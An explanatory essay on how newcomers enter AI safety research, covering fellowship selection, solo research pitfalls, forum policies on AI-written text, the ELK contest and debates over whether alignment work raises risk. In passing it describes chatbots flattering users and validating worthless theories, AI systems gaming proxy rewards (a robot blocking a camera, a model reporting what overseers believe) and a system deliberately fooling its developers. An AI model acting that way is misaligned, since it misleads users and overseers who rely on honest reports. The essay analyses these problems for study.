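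Teichman presents these as impressions from interviews, not measurements. MATS also has some stake in the conclusion, because a shortage of people who can work independently is a reason to fund a programme that trains them. Still, the explanation would show why employers complain of a talent shortage even though good applicants cannot find jobs.

### From fellowship to job

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. Żurek, who cites these figures, thinks that most other programmes probably do no better and that short or remote ones may do worse. MATS admits one applicant in 18, so the success of its alumni is unsurprising, and the 80% figure doesn't measure how many of them would have found similar work without the fellowship.

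A late-2025 survey of MATS alumni found even better results, but only 123 people responded, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were overrepresented. The results table is also flawed. Of 18 respondents from one cohort, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. Either the categories overlap almost completely or someone miscoded the answers, so these figures can't confirm the 80%.

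The survey is more useful for explaining why the fellowship helped. The most common answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24 and a reference from a mentor 21. The last three can get a fellow hired over someone else without making her a better researcher. That is good for her, but improving her skill is worth more to the field.

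Employers rely heavily on references because supervision is scarce and a bad hire would waste it. Teichman's interviewees trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a colleague's, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Part of a fellowship's value is that an established researcher watches the newcomer work for three months. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people.

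Hiring varies by organisation and by type of job. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* notes that some organisations devote one or two interview rounds to safety while others test it throughout, and advises candidates to ask recruiters how to prepare. At the leading AI companies, research jobs are separate from jobs building safety measures into products. The product jobs require senior software engineering skills, and the companies mostly fill them with engineers they already employ. An experienced engineer who wants one of these jobs may have a better chance by taking an ordinary engineering job at such a company and transferring later than by applying to a fellowship.

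Security is another exception to the general oversupply of junior candidates. Żurek cites an analysis of AI lab jobs advertised by 80,000 Hours, which found that nearly half required information-security skills, and she knows of very few programmes that teach them. She also thinks research managers are particularly hard to find, and points out that a great research manager need not be a great researcher.

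### What one more applicant changes

Suppose a capable software engineer applies to MATS and gets the last available place. In summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on its waiting list whom at least one stream had been willing to rank, and one of them would otherwise have had her place. If selection near the top is largely guesswork, MATS can't be confident that she is better than the person she displaced, so on average she will add little to the field.

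A stronger pool of applicants could still raise the standard of those who get in. MATS's mentors gave average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts, even though the selection process changed. According to the analysis, this means that the quality of the pool limits the quality of the fellows more than the choice of tests does. If so, outstanding applicants would help, but average ones would mostly add to the reviewers' work. The ratings are weak evidence, though, because mentors may have become more demanding as fellows improved.

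An applicant adds much more by filling a place that would otherwise stay empty than by taking one from someone else. Żurek says that many fellowships accept only a tiny share of applicants and still admit fewer people than they have room for. These programmes must believe that most applicants fall below the standard they need, or they would fill the places. An applicant above that standard therefore adds a fellow without displacing anyone. Someone experienced enough to mentor also displaces nobody, and lets a programme take more people.

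Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship with an acceptance rate of about 3.5%, approaches the decision from the applicant's side in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*. Its example is an undergraduate with a 2% chance of a place. The fellowship would pay her £7,500, against £3,000 from part-time work, and she puts £8,000 on the other benefits, including the good her research might do. Applying costs £80 of her time and teaches her something worth £10. The expected gain is

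0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) − 80 + 10 = £180

so she should apply.

This is sensible career advice, but the calculation counts good that the next applicant might have done anyway. If the whole £8,000 is benefit to the world, and the person she displaces would have produced 90% of it, she adds only £800 and the expected gain falls to £36. She still gains by applying, mainly because of the stipend.

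A reader of Pivotal's post objected that people who are already applying for as many things as they can manage must give up another application, perhaps one with better odds, to try for a fellowship like this. The reader also suspected that a few applicants have a good chance and most have almost none, so the average acceptance rate describes hardly anyone's chances. Pivotal's author replied that the months of the fellowship matter far more than the hours spent applying, and that acceptance rates across the field had probably been stable for about two years because programmes had grown with demand. Pivotal itself went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Neither reply answers the second objection, which seems correct. Applicants should care about their own chances, and the best guide Pivotal can offer them is a comparison with past fellows.

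### What a rejection reveals

Rejection from a very selective fellowship is weak evidence that an applicant lacks ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of applicants would make good researchers, and that a fellowship admits 20% of these and 4% of the rest. Its acceptance rate is then 5.6%, close to MATS's. A rejection lowers the probability that an applicant would make a good researcher from 10% to 8.5%. Five rejections would lower it to about 4% if the decisions were independent, but the real fall would be smaller because programmes look at similar things.

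Nine in ten applicants passed MATS's first screen, so rejection there is a much worse sign than rejection at the final stage, unless the applicant filled out the form carelessly or applied to the wrong track.

Programmes also sometimes disagree about the same applicant. The applicant whom OpenAI's team chose had been rejected by eight other MATS streams, the Astra fellowship and OpenAI's own safety fellowship. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* followed 23 people who had trained under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. Fourteen of them failed the common screen, but eight of those 14 still ended up on a ranked list, probably Nanda's. He had seen them work, which gave him information the screen didn't include. None of 892 other people who failed the screen made a list, so an ordinary applicant who fails it shouldn't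 expect to be ranked.

Rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* complains that rejection emails soothe the candidate but obscure the reason, and that each fellowship then reviews the same promising people from scratch. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on rejection letters from 20 organisations. Almost all invited the applicant to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which doesn't help people who have already finished its courses. MATS and a few others gave more useful feedback. One person who reached the last stage got long, specific feedback on a work test, much of it written by a language model.

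### Testing fit without an admissions committee

People can learn more about their fit from doing technical work than from unexplained rejections. Google DeepMind's test for research engineers, reproducing a paper in a few hundred hours, gives newcomers a definite task. Three hundred hours is about seven months at ten hours a week, far longer than any application takes. Those who finish will know whether they can debug a long experiment alone and whether they can tolerate doing it, and they will have code to show employers. Those who hate the work can find that out in the first fifty hours.

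Reproducing a paper resembles the sustained, lightly supervised work that Teichman's interviewees wanted people to be able to do. It doesn't test research taste, because the question comes from the original paper. The employers Teichman interviewed expected taste to matter more as AI takes over routine work. A newcomer who has reproduced one paper can test their taste a little by designing a follow-up experiment that the paper doesn't suggest and asking a researcher whether the result would be worth having. Published work also helps with admission. In MATS's analyses, reviewers' grades for publication record were the most consistent signal, and references from AI safety organisations counted for more than other references.

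### Ready-made talent in consultancies

If training juniors takes scarce mentors, the field could instead hire people who already know how to do the work. That idea was behind *How much technical talent is there?*, the study of IT consultancies funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Schons and colleagues screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services. From employees' résumés, they estimated that about 1,121 people at these firms had the skills for machine-learning research, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

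Even that wide interval may be too narrow. When Schons and colleagues checked their method against résumés that people had judged by hand, it wrongly accepted about 7% of unqualified people. Without correction, that error rate would produce more than 200,000 false positives among three million employees, so the estimate depends heavily on how the statistical model corrects for them. The method also counted only nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which is obviously wrong. Schons and colleagues attribute this error to assumptions designed for consultancies and a lack of full résumés for Anthropic employees.

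Their work trial is better evidence because they watched firms do the job. They approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the 403, and eight took part in a three-day trial in July and August 2025. The firms had to extend a method that makes a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, add it to an existing codebase and write up the results. Three firms scored above 90% and were recommended, two were recommended conditionally and three failed. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30 and 40%, though these were mid-2025 models and later ones may do much better.

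The eight firms show that some people can carry out demanding alignment experiments without years in the field or a fellowship. But the sample is small and self-selected, so it can't show how many of the 1,121 would pass. The firms charged $45 to $350 an hour, and even the strongest wanted an outside research lead, such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcome and be responsible for the direction of the work. The consultancies would therefore need time from the same senior researchers who are too busy to supervise new fellows.

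## Why research done alone often fails, and when it succeeds

A fellowship gives newcomers a mentor who can tell them early that an idea won't work. People who don't get into one, or never apply, often start alone. They can read the same papers and run many of the same experiments, but they may be wrong for a long time without finding out.

Alignment theorists rarely learn of a mistake as quickly as a programmer whose code crashes, because nobody can yet test a proposal for controlling a system far more capable than people. Instead, they look for a counterexample, a situation in which the proposal would fail even if everyone carried it out correctly. An experienced researcher who has seen similar proposals can often find one in minutes. Someone working alone doesn't have that help, and may miss the counterexample because they want their idea to be true.

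Experiments help only if they measure the right thing. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum where researchers publish and discuss a lot of alignment work, guessed that many newcomers who post interpretability experiments there did write and run the code. But they then judge the altered model by asking it simple questions in English, and the answers mean very little.

In the same discussion, a programmer described two failures that look alike from outside. A friend who was new to computer science wanted to draw lines on images that would fool an image classifier. He stored the lines' widths and angles in the right data format, but his code didn't let the optimiser calculate how changing an angle would change the classifier's answer. The code ran, but the error rate never rose. He couldn't see why, and needed a course or a teacher. The programmer had once failed to reproduce a paper on genetic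 algorithms because of one gap in knowledge, an outdated idea of how they work. But the programmer knew what success should look like, recognised the failure and went to find a working version.

### How first proposals go wrong

Many first proposals repeat ideas that researchers have already examined. One reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posted two rough ideas in the discussion that ARC thought its published counterexamples already covered. The reader still couldn't see how the counterexamples applied, and asked. Other proposals are worded so loosely that no observation could contradict them. Still others solve the problem by assuming a component, such as an honest inspector, that is as hard to build as the original system.

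A common first proposal is to train an AI system to value human happiness. The developers can't measure happiness directly, so they might score how happy people say they are, from 0 to 10. Improving people's lives would raise that score, but so would drugging them, threatening anyone who gives a low score, or altering the records. A weak system can't do much of this, so the proposal might seem to work until the system became powerful.

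The usual fix is to have people inspect the results and reward only real happiness, but they will also reward fake happiness if it looks real to them. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a simpler version of this problem. An AI operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, and its developers want to train it to tell the truth about whether a robber has taken the diamond. If the robber tampers with the camera, the people watching will believe that the diamond is still there.

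Suppose the developers train the AI on 1,000 questions about the vault and reward it when its answer matches theirs. It could learn to report the truth or to report what the people watching would believe. If the people were wrong about 20 of the questions, a truthful system would score 980 and one that reported their beliefs would score 1,000. Removing every mistake from the training questions would not solve the problem, because both systems would then score 1,000. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that the training then does not favor truthful answers. Similarly, a system trained to make people happy could learn to do that or to make its inspectors think it had.

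A beginner might suggest using a second AI to check the first, but someone would also have to train the second AI to be honest. Even a perfect measure of happiness would leave open whose happiness counts and how much unhappiness today is acceptable for more happiness later.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) counterexamples show that the proposal to train a system for happiness gives no reason to expect success, which its author could have learned from an afternoon's reading or a ten-minute conversation. They don't prove that such a system would fail. ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, and its *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that the counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

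### What chatbots changed

Chatbots have made such mistakes harder to notice. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, explains that training on human ratings makes a model very good at inferring what a user wants to hear. If the user seems to want to be a serious researcher close to a discovery, the model replies as an admiring assistant. This training has the same flaw as the happiness proposal, because it rewards approval and people sometimes approve of things that are false.

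The post reports from personal experience that a chatbot would call any idea good if its coherence was above about three out of ten. Asking for brutal honesty only made it criticise everything, which is no more useful. Newer models may give better assessments, but an isolated researcher can't easily tell whether a model's praise reflects the idea or the way they presented it.

Fluent AI writing adds to the problem because someone with a vague idea can produce a paper with an abstract, equations and references in a day, and it will read much the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless. The post also warned that models could handle the basics of almost every field but were poor on fine details at the frontier, which made their help unreliable for original work.

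eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, wrote for people who believe they have made a discovery with a large language model (LLM). Typically the author has published no peer-reviewed research in the field, the conversation has gone on for a long time, and the theory combines several subjects under newly invented terms. The model may even have said that the author's doubts are a sign that the theory is right.

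The essay proposes three checks, the first of which takes a few minutes. The researcher describes the work to a leading model that has no record of the earlier conversations, and asks whether the work is valid, new and mathematically correct. The request shouldn't reveal whose work it is, because models tend to reassure authors. The researcher should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and should not take criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

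The second step is to turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, register its predictions in advance, and run an experiment that could prove it false. If the experiment doesn't disprove the idea, the third step is to write it up as briefly and clearly as possible and politely ask other people for comments.

One reader objected that much good science involves no hypothesis or experiment. They would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. The reader's standard seems better for alignment theory, much of which can't be tested by experiment. The first check also has a weakness, because it uses one language model to judge what another has encouraged. A fresh model's criticism is worth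 following up, but its approval is weak evidence.

### What the submissions cost reviewers

Many of these theories end up on LessWrong. In July 2025, Raemon, one of the forum's moderators, reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of an emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Raemon then used a colleague's table to correct the average to about 8 a day, which had once been less than 1. A reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such material, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

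The moderators' full queue was longer, with about 30 new users each morning and sometimes 60. Raemon's impression was that they rejected more than half, and probably more than three quarters, as poor AI-written text. At a hypothetical five minutes each, reviewing 30 would take two and a half hours a day. One post in LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from that summer opens with a note saying that a human wrote it and used ChatGPT only for editing and summarising. The moderators rejected it under their rule against heavily AI-assisted work, and rejected another post as difficult to evaluate.

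About eight months later, Raemon was seeing far fewer accounts of awakened chatbots, but the new submissions were harder to judge. A typical author had a degree in another subject and had spent months working on interpretability experiments with ChatGPT. The work looked plausible at a glance, but the author usually didn't explain why the experiment was interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these submissions were legitimate.

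Reviewers elsewhere have had similar trouble. SocArXiv, an open archive of social science papers, turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, and took other research on AI only case by case. Cohen (2026), its director, said the pause was partly to ease the pressure on moderators. Moderators at the EA Forum (2026), where people discuss how to do the most good, often see posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, which readers discover only after reading them. Some readers now stop at the first sign of AI prose, so a newcomer whose writing sounds like a chatbot's may lose them before they reach a good idea.

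### The rules on AI-written text

In March 2025 LessWrong allowed people to write with AI help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided the typical chatbot style. It suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words. A later note limits this guidance to established users and bars first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text.

Since March 2026, LessWrong has required established users to put AI-written text in labelled blocks that name the model. The rule also covers AI-written text that a person edited and human-written text that a model substantially revised. Light editing, research with AI help and code need no label. Software rejects posts if their unlabelled text scores too high on AI detection, even posts from established users, and the moderators decided to lower the threshold. A first post that consists largely of labelled blocks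 probably won't get approval either, so newcomers are better off writing the text themselves.

LessWrong's reason was that readers assume the author believes a sentence and could explain why. When a model wrote the sentence, the author may discover under questioning that they don't hold the view. This matters especially for newcomers, who can't learn much from criticism of an argument they didn't make.

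The EA Forum decided to label AI-written posts instead of banning them. Since July 2026, detection software has marked posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and readers decide whether to keep reading. The forum had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed help that they didn't need to, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts that they had barely changed.

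Some critics think LessWrong's rules exclude good work. Neel Nanda dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style and edits the result. He objected that the rules, as LessWrong first presented them, would have required labels on several of his widely read posts. The moderators replied that the posts looked fine and would have passed the detector, and they agreed that dictated text with light editing needed no label. They also offered to check other heavily edited posts before publication. But Nanda is well known, and a first-time writer making the same case would have no track record to support it.

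Detectors also make mistakes. One new member reported that detectors rated three papers he wrote without AI as 55 to 70% likely to be AI-generated. He said vendors claim error rates below 1%, while independent studies often find much higher rates, some above 10%. If seven of LessWrong's 30 daily newcomers write their own posts, a detector that wrongly rejected 1% of those posts would turn away about 25 honest newcomers a year, and one that wrongly rejected 10% would turn away about 250, unless a moderator corrected the mistakes. These newcomers would lose a possible source of feedback.

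Another critic argued that people who guide AI agents to do good alignment research have to do the work and then also persuade readers to look past the AI label. A moderator pointed to the list of rejected posts in reply, and doubted that unlabelled AI text would improve the forum. The critic's objection will become stronger if agents get better at research.

*issue with ai alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, by a newcomer whose submission was also rejected, argues that diversity gives a forum an advantage and asks for someone to explain the mistake in terms the author can understand. The request is fair, and an explanation might have saved the author months. But a few volunteers or staff can't teach 30 people a day, and they have little reason to try with most of the submissions.

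### The case for thinking independently

Some experienced researchers also think the field lacks independent thought. A theorist who has worked on alignment for about ten years argues that the most important problems are hard to explain, so people working on them get less funding and find fewer mentors and collaborators. Newcomers also tend to adopt the field's assumptions about what is worth studying, and can spend years on a question without asking whether those assumptions are right. The theorist advises them to learn what others have found but to defer as little as possible about which problems matter, since nobody has a reliable list of them.

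The theorist offers little encouragement to try, believing that stopping the development of more capable AI matters more and that enhancing human intelligence is a better investment than alignment research. The theorist also warns against superficial originality, such as asking "alignment to what?" and ignoring what people in the field have learned. The theorist recommends that beginners invent complete proposals for a safe system, perhaps five in a row, and work out the fundamental reason each one fails. Complete proposals are better practice because a partial one may leave out the difficult part.

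Someone who can criticize their own ideas well supplies much of the criticism that a mentor would otherwise provide. But few people are good at this, and those who aren't will have trouble noticing. They can't judge an idea by whether the field ignores it, because other researchers may ignore an important idea that they don't understand as well as a mistaken one that they don't want to discuss.

### A contest open to outsiders

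In early 2022, ARC tested how useful outsiders could be by offering prizes for solutions to the problem of the diamond in the vault. It calls the general problem of getting a model to answer plain questions honestly, when it has the answers, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended the contest to people without much background. The subject was new enough to need few prerequisites, and the organisers invited naive questions. Entrants only had to propose a single training strategy that survived the known counterexamples, and they could imitate worked examples of strategies and the counterexamples to them.

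The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one in six proposals won a full prize, nearly three times the rate at which MATS makes offers, though awarding a prize is a smaller commitment than offering a place.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 for eight winners, although it lists only seven different names, one of them a pseudonym. It doesn't give their occupations or say how much alignment research they had done, so these figures can't show how well complete outsiders did. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board, so at least one successful entrant was already close to ARC.

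The contest also didn't solve the problem. ARC was still working on the problem when it published a later paper on a mathematical question central to its approach, and a LessWrong moderator looking back on the contest knew of no entry that people had considered extremely promising. ARC paid for useful steps, spending an average of about $1,400 per proposal received, and its staff also had to read all 197 proposals.

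That interpretation is hard to defend. The AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest that ran from 2017 to 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to LessWrong, and awarded prizes to 6, 5, 2 and 4 people. The organisers blamed the decline in entries partly on a lack of prestige, and also said that running the prize took a lot of their time.

### Which solo work people took up

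Nobody seems to have compared successful and unsuccessful solo projects systematically, so the evidence comes from individual cases. One winner of the AI Alignment Prize was a student who worked on his entry for 5 to 10 hours a week over a few months, alongside coursework and research on molecule design. He worked mostly by thinking about it on walks and in dull classes. The entry was about whitelisting, a method that allows an AI system to cause only approved kinds of change in its surroundings. He had the central idea within an hour of starting to think about a well-known paper on safety problems.

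An established researcher then pointed out what seemed to be the method's worst flaw, called clinginess, in which the system tends to stop other people from making changes as well. The student found an answer after about five hours of thought, then spent three hours making the argument precise and five making it presentable. He did nearly all of this alone, but he had taken the problem from a published paper, and the researcher had told him exactly what to fix.

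Another researcher, Davidad, won a retroactive prize when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the ELK contest. He estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. ARC later announced a $10,000 prize for a proposal of Viteri's own. Viteri's comment could help Davidad without either working under the other, because both wrote about the same problem where the other could read it.

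Feedback was just as useful to an ELK entrant who didn't win. The entrant had proposed training many models and picking out the honest ones by their unusual behaviour on strange inputs, assuming that honest models would be rare. Another participant replied that a model can imitate human beliefs in exponentially many ways, each more likely to arise than honesty, so the honest models wouldn't stand out. The entrant concluded that the whole approach was a dead end.

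The student, Davidad and the unsuccessful entrant all worked on questions that other people had already stated precisely, and wrote answers short enough for a busy expert to check. The rejected submissions that Raemon describes may have taken months of work, but they usually leave a moderator to work out what the question was and why the answer would matter. One of eggsyntax's readers suggested approaching people much earlier, by sending a polite email with one or two brief results and asking what to do next.

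## How alignment research can increase the risk

A successful alignment project can do more harm than a failed one, which wastes some of its author's time and perhaps a reviewer's. A method that makes an AI system do what people want also makes it more useful, and useful systems attract money, customers and competitors. Some people who are very worried about the danger from AI believe that much alignment research has increased it.

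In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe several ways alignment research could increase the risk, to guide governments and foundations that support such research. They are still confident that funders can avoid enough of the harm for the work to be very beneficial overall.

### Helping AI companies go faster

Alignment results can also make AI systems more powerful or easier to sell, an effect called capability spillover. A company that sells a better-behaved model has more money to train the next one, and its engineers can use the model to help build its successor. Researchers can also pass on ideas by accident. Guest and colleagues mention a group that credited interpretability research with inspiring its method for handling longer texts. Warnings can backfire too, because someone who hears that AI could become powerful enough to end civilisation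 may decide to build it first. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

Safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI capabilities may be small compared with what capabilities researchers achieve on purpose. Suppose ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on safety, and the two groups are equally skilled. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities work, the capabilities workforce would grow by only 10%. Their accidental contribution while working on safety should be well below that.

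This calculation weights all contributions equally. But a single method that removed an obstacle to selling AI could matter far more than its inventors' share of the workforce would suggest, and critics think RLHF was such a method.

### The dispute over RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. When he started, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work, partly because more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, need the same machinery. He also thought researchers would learn more about RLHF's weaknesses by building it than by arguing about it.

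Critics point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit.

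Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation, was easy for the public to use, and revealed progress people had not noticed. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. He also thought other developers would probably have adopted RLHF even if nobody had worked on it for safety reasons.

The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence against him. Microsoft had apparently trained it with the next best method, and the critic thought it behaved too badly to be a viable product. But this argument relied on an outsider's guess about the training, and one bad launch doesn't show that a more careful team would have failed with the same method.

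Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size, and guessed that it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic thought the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, which would raise the effect from one or two weeks to between three and ten. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had intensified the race much more than this.

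Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner. He was judging his own career, and nobody can check the estimate. Still, RLHF is one of the most commercially important methods alignment researchers have produced, so a typical alignment paper probably speeds up AI much less.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either achieved nothing for safety, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that developing a method sooner can be valuable even if someone else would eventually have developed it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good reply, though getting the method sooner also brings its commercial effects sooner. He also argued that holding RLHF back would gain less time than it seems, because people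 would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they discovered what it could do.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes a broader objection. He thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, is the power it would give to whoever used it, for example to design a pandemic virus. He argues that even a perfectly obedient ASI would pose this danger, and that alignment research brings it closer by making ASI easier to develop commercially. Companies already have good reason to pay for alignment, he argues, but the market doesn't supply enough protection against dangerous technologies.

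*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches safe. Societies protect themselves from fire with better materials, alarms and building codes rather than by making matches safe. Nielsen calls Christiano's defence of RLHF "thoughtful but unconvincing", but he doesn't estimate how much time has been lost because of alignment research.

Nielsen also opposes uncontrolled systems, and he includes technical alignment among the things a safe civilisation needs. His argument is weaker if loss of control is a large part of the danger. An AI system that people had put in charge of robots and infrastructure could do enormous damage without inventing a new weapon. Someone should accept somewhat faster AI development in return for better control if they think loss of control is the main threat, but very little acceleration if they worry mostly about what people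 will do with obedient AI.

### Why a few lost years could matter

Researchers sometimes defend work that advances both alignment and capabilities by saying it advances alignment more. Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this defence because some alignment research takes a long time no matter how many people work on it.

In his illustration, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each. Every step in a chain depends on the one before, so adding people can't shorten it.

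Suppose AGI is 26 years away. If four people start on the chains now, they will finish with a year to spare. Meanwhile, 180 other people complete all 900 person-years of parallel work, but their results make AI more profitable and bring AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives after 24 years, when the field has finished 996 of the 1,000 person-years but each chain still needs another year. If the 180 had started in year 20, they would have finished alongside the chains, leaving little time for their results to speed up AGI.

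Soares thinks that observing how present models behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds is mostly serial. He compares the serial work to general relativity, which he thinks needed someone to spend years rebuilding the basic ideas. Some fields had to wait for a new generation that had learned the old concepts but was young enough to replace them. He is therefore more tolerant of agent foundations research spilling over into AI capabilities, since it also advances the serial work. But he warns that unusual ideas could speed up AI a great deal if they speed it up at all.

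The conclusion depends on how long the chains take. If they took 10 years, bringing AGI forward from year 26 to year 24 would leave 14 years to spare. If there were no chains, 200 people could do all 1,000 person-years in five years, and the field would need recruits more than time. If the chains took 30 years, the field would fail even if nobody sped up AI. In this model, losing two years causes failure only if the chains would otherwise have finished with less than two years to spare.

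Nobody knows how much time there is to spare, but the model can include that uncertainty. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, and the chains take 25 years. The chance of finishing them in time is then 62.5%. Bringing AGI forward by two years lowers that chance to 57.5%. Bringing it forward by only one to four weeks, Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT, lowers the chance by about 0.05 to 0.2 percentage points. An alignment result that raised humanity's chances by even that much would be remarkable.

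Critics also doubt that the chains exist. Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering projects can often go faster with more people, as they have in wartime. Alignment might never need a complete theory. Researchers could find methods good enough for each generation of models, then use those models to help align the next. This would work only if AI improved gradually and alignment stayed ahead of it.

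If AGI arrives by 2029, as in the fastest scenario that Benjamin Todd describes, no 25-year chain can finish in time unless governments stop AI development. Someone who believes that alignment needs such a chain and that AGI will arrive this soon has a strong reason to work on stopping AI development, which is close to the position MIRI reached.

### Safe enough to sell

Alignment research can also do harm by succeeding only partly. A company won't release a system that behaves so badly it would probably ruin the company, and releasing a thoroughly safe system does no harm. Guest and colleagues call the range between these the "dangerous valley", where releasing the system is a good bet for the company but a bad one for everyone else.

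In an example with invented numbers, releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and bring other people $10 billion in benefits. A catastrophe would cost the developer all $50 billion it has and cost the world $2 trillion in total. The developer gains on average from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society gains only if the chance is below 1%.

Suppose alignment researchers reduce that chance from 30% to 10%. The developer would not have released the system at 30%, but it does at 10%, which brings $20 billion in benefits and $200 billion in expected losses. If the researchers had reduced the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss would have been $10 billion and the release would have been worthwhile.

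The result reverses if the developer would have released the system anyway, perhaps because it underestimated the risk or feared a rival. Then reducing the chance from 30% to 10% prevents $400 billion in expected losses. The valley is therefore a problem only with developers who would hold back a terrible system but release a mediocre one. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block a profitable release that was too dangerous.

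A company may also release a dangerous system because it wrongly believes that alignment has worked. Researchers once trained a robot to grasp objects while people judged its success through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. A more capable system could fool its developers deliberately. Companies may also exaggerate their safety work to improve their reputation or avoid regulation.

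Even a method that works on current systems can mislead people if it stops working on later ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been lucky that Microsoft didn't use RLHF to make Bing's chatbot better behaved. The chatbot's odd behaviour drew public attention to alignment without doing much harm, whereas a polished product might have made people think the problem was solved. Christiano doubts that visible faults push developers towards deeper solutions. He expects developers who notice the faults to use RLHF or some cruder fix, and points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study what goes wrong.

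Bing's chatbot is some evidence that embarrassing failures attract attention, but not that they lead to better research. Researchers, including beginners writing a first paper, can reduce the danger of false assurance with little effort by stating which hazards they tested and whether they expect a method to work on more capable systems.

### When only careful companies adopt the results

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, makes almost the opposite complaint to capability spillover. It argues that safety research slows down the wrong companies, on the basis of four premises:

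- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
- Companies with high safety standards develop AI more slowly than companies with low standards.
- Reckless companies are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong policy work, careful companies will adopt more of the safety measures that outside researchers propose.

If all four are true, each new safety measure puts the careful companies a little further behind. The reckless ones attract more investment and use their better models to improve the next ones, so their lead keeps growing. According to the post, the race would be closer with less safety research, and a careful company might win it. If research and policy were both strong, regulators could make every company meet the same standards. The post therefore recommends spending more on policy and advocacy, if possible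 without cutting research.

The second premise is the weakest, as the post's author suspects. Testing takes time and computing power, and a company whose model fails may have to retrain it. But customers may prefer a model that doesn't leak their data, and a reckless company could lose months to a serious failure. The author answers that the worst kinds of misalignment might stay hidden until it was too late, so they wouldn't slow a reckless company down. That may be true of an AI takeover, but companies would notice many lesser faults much sooner.

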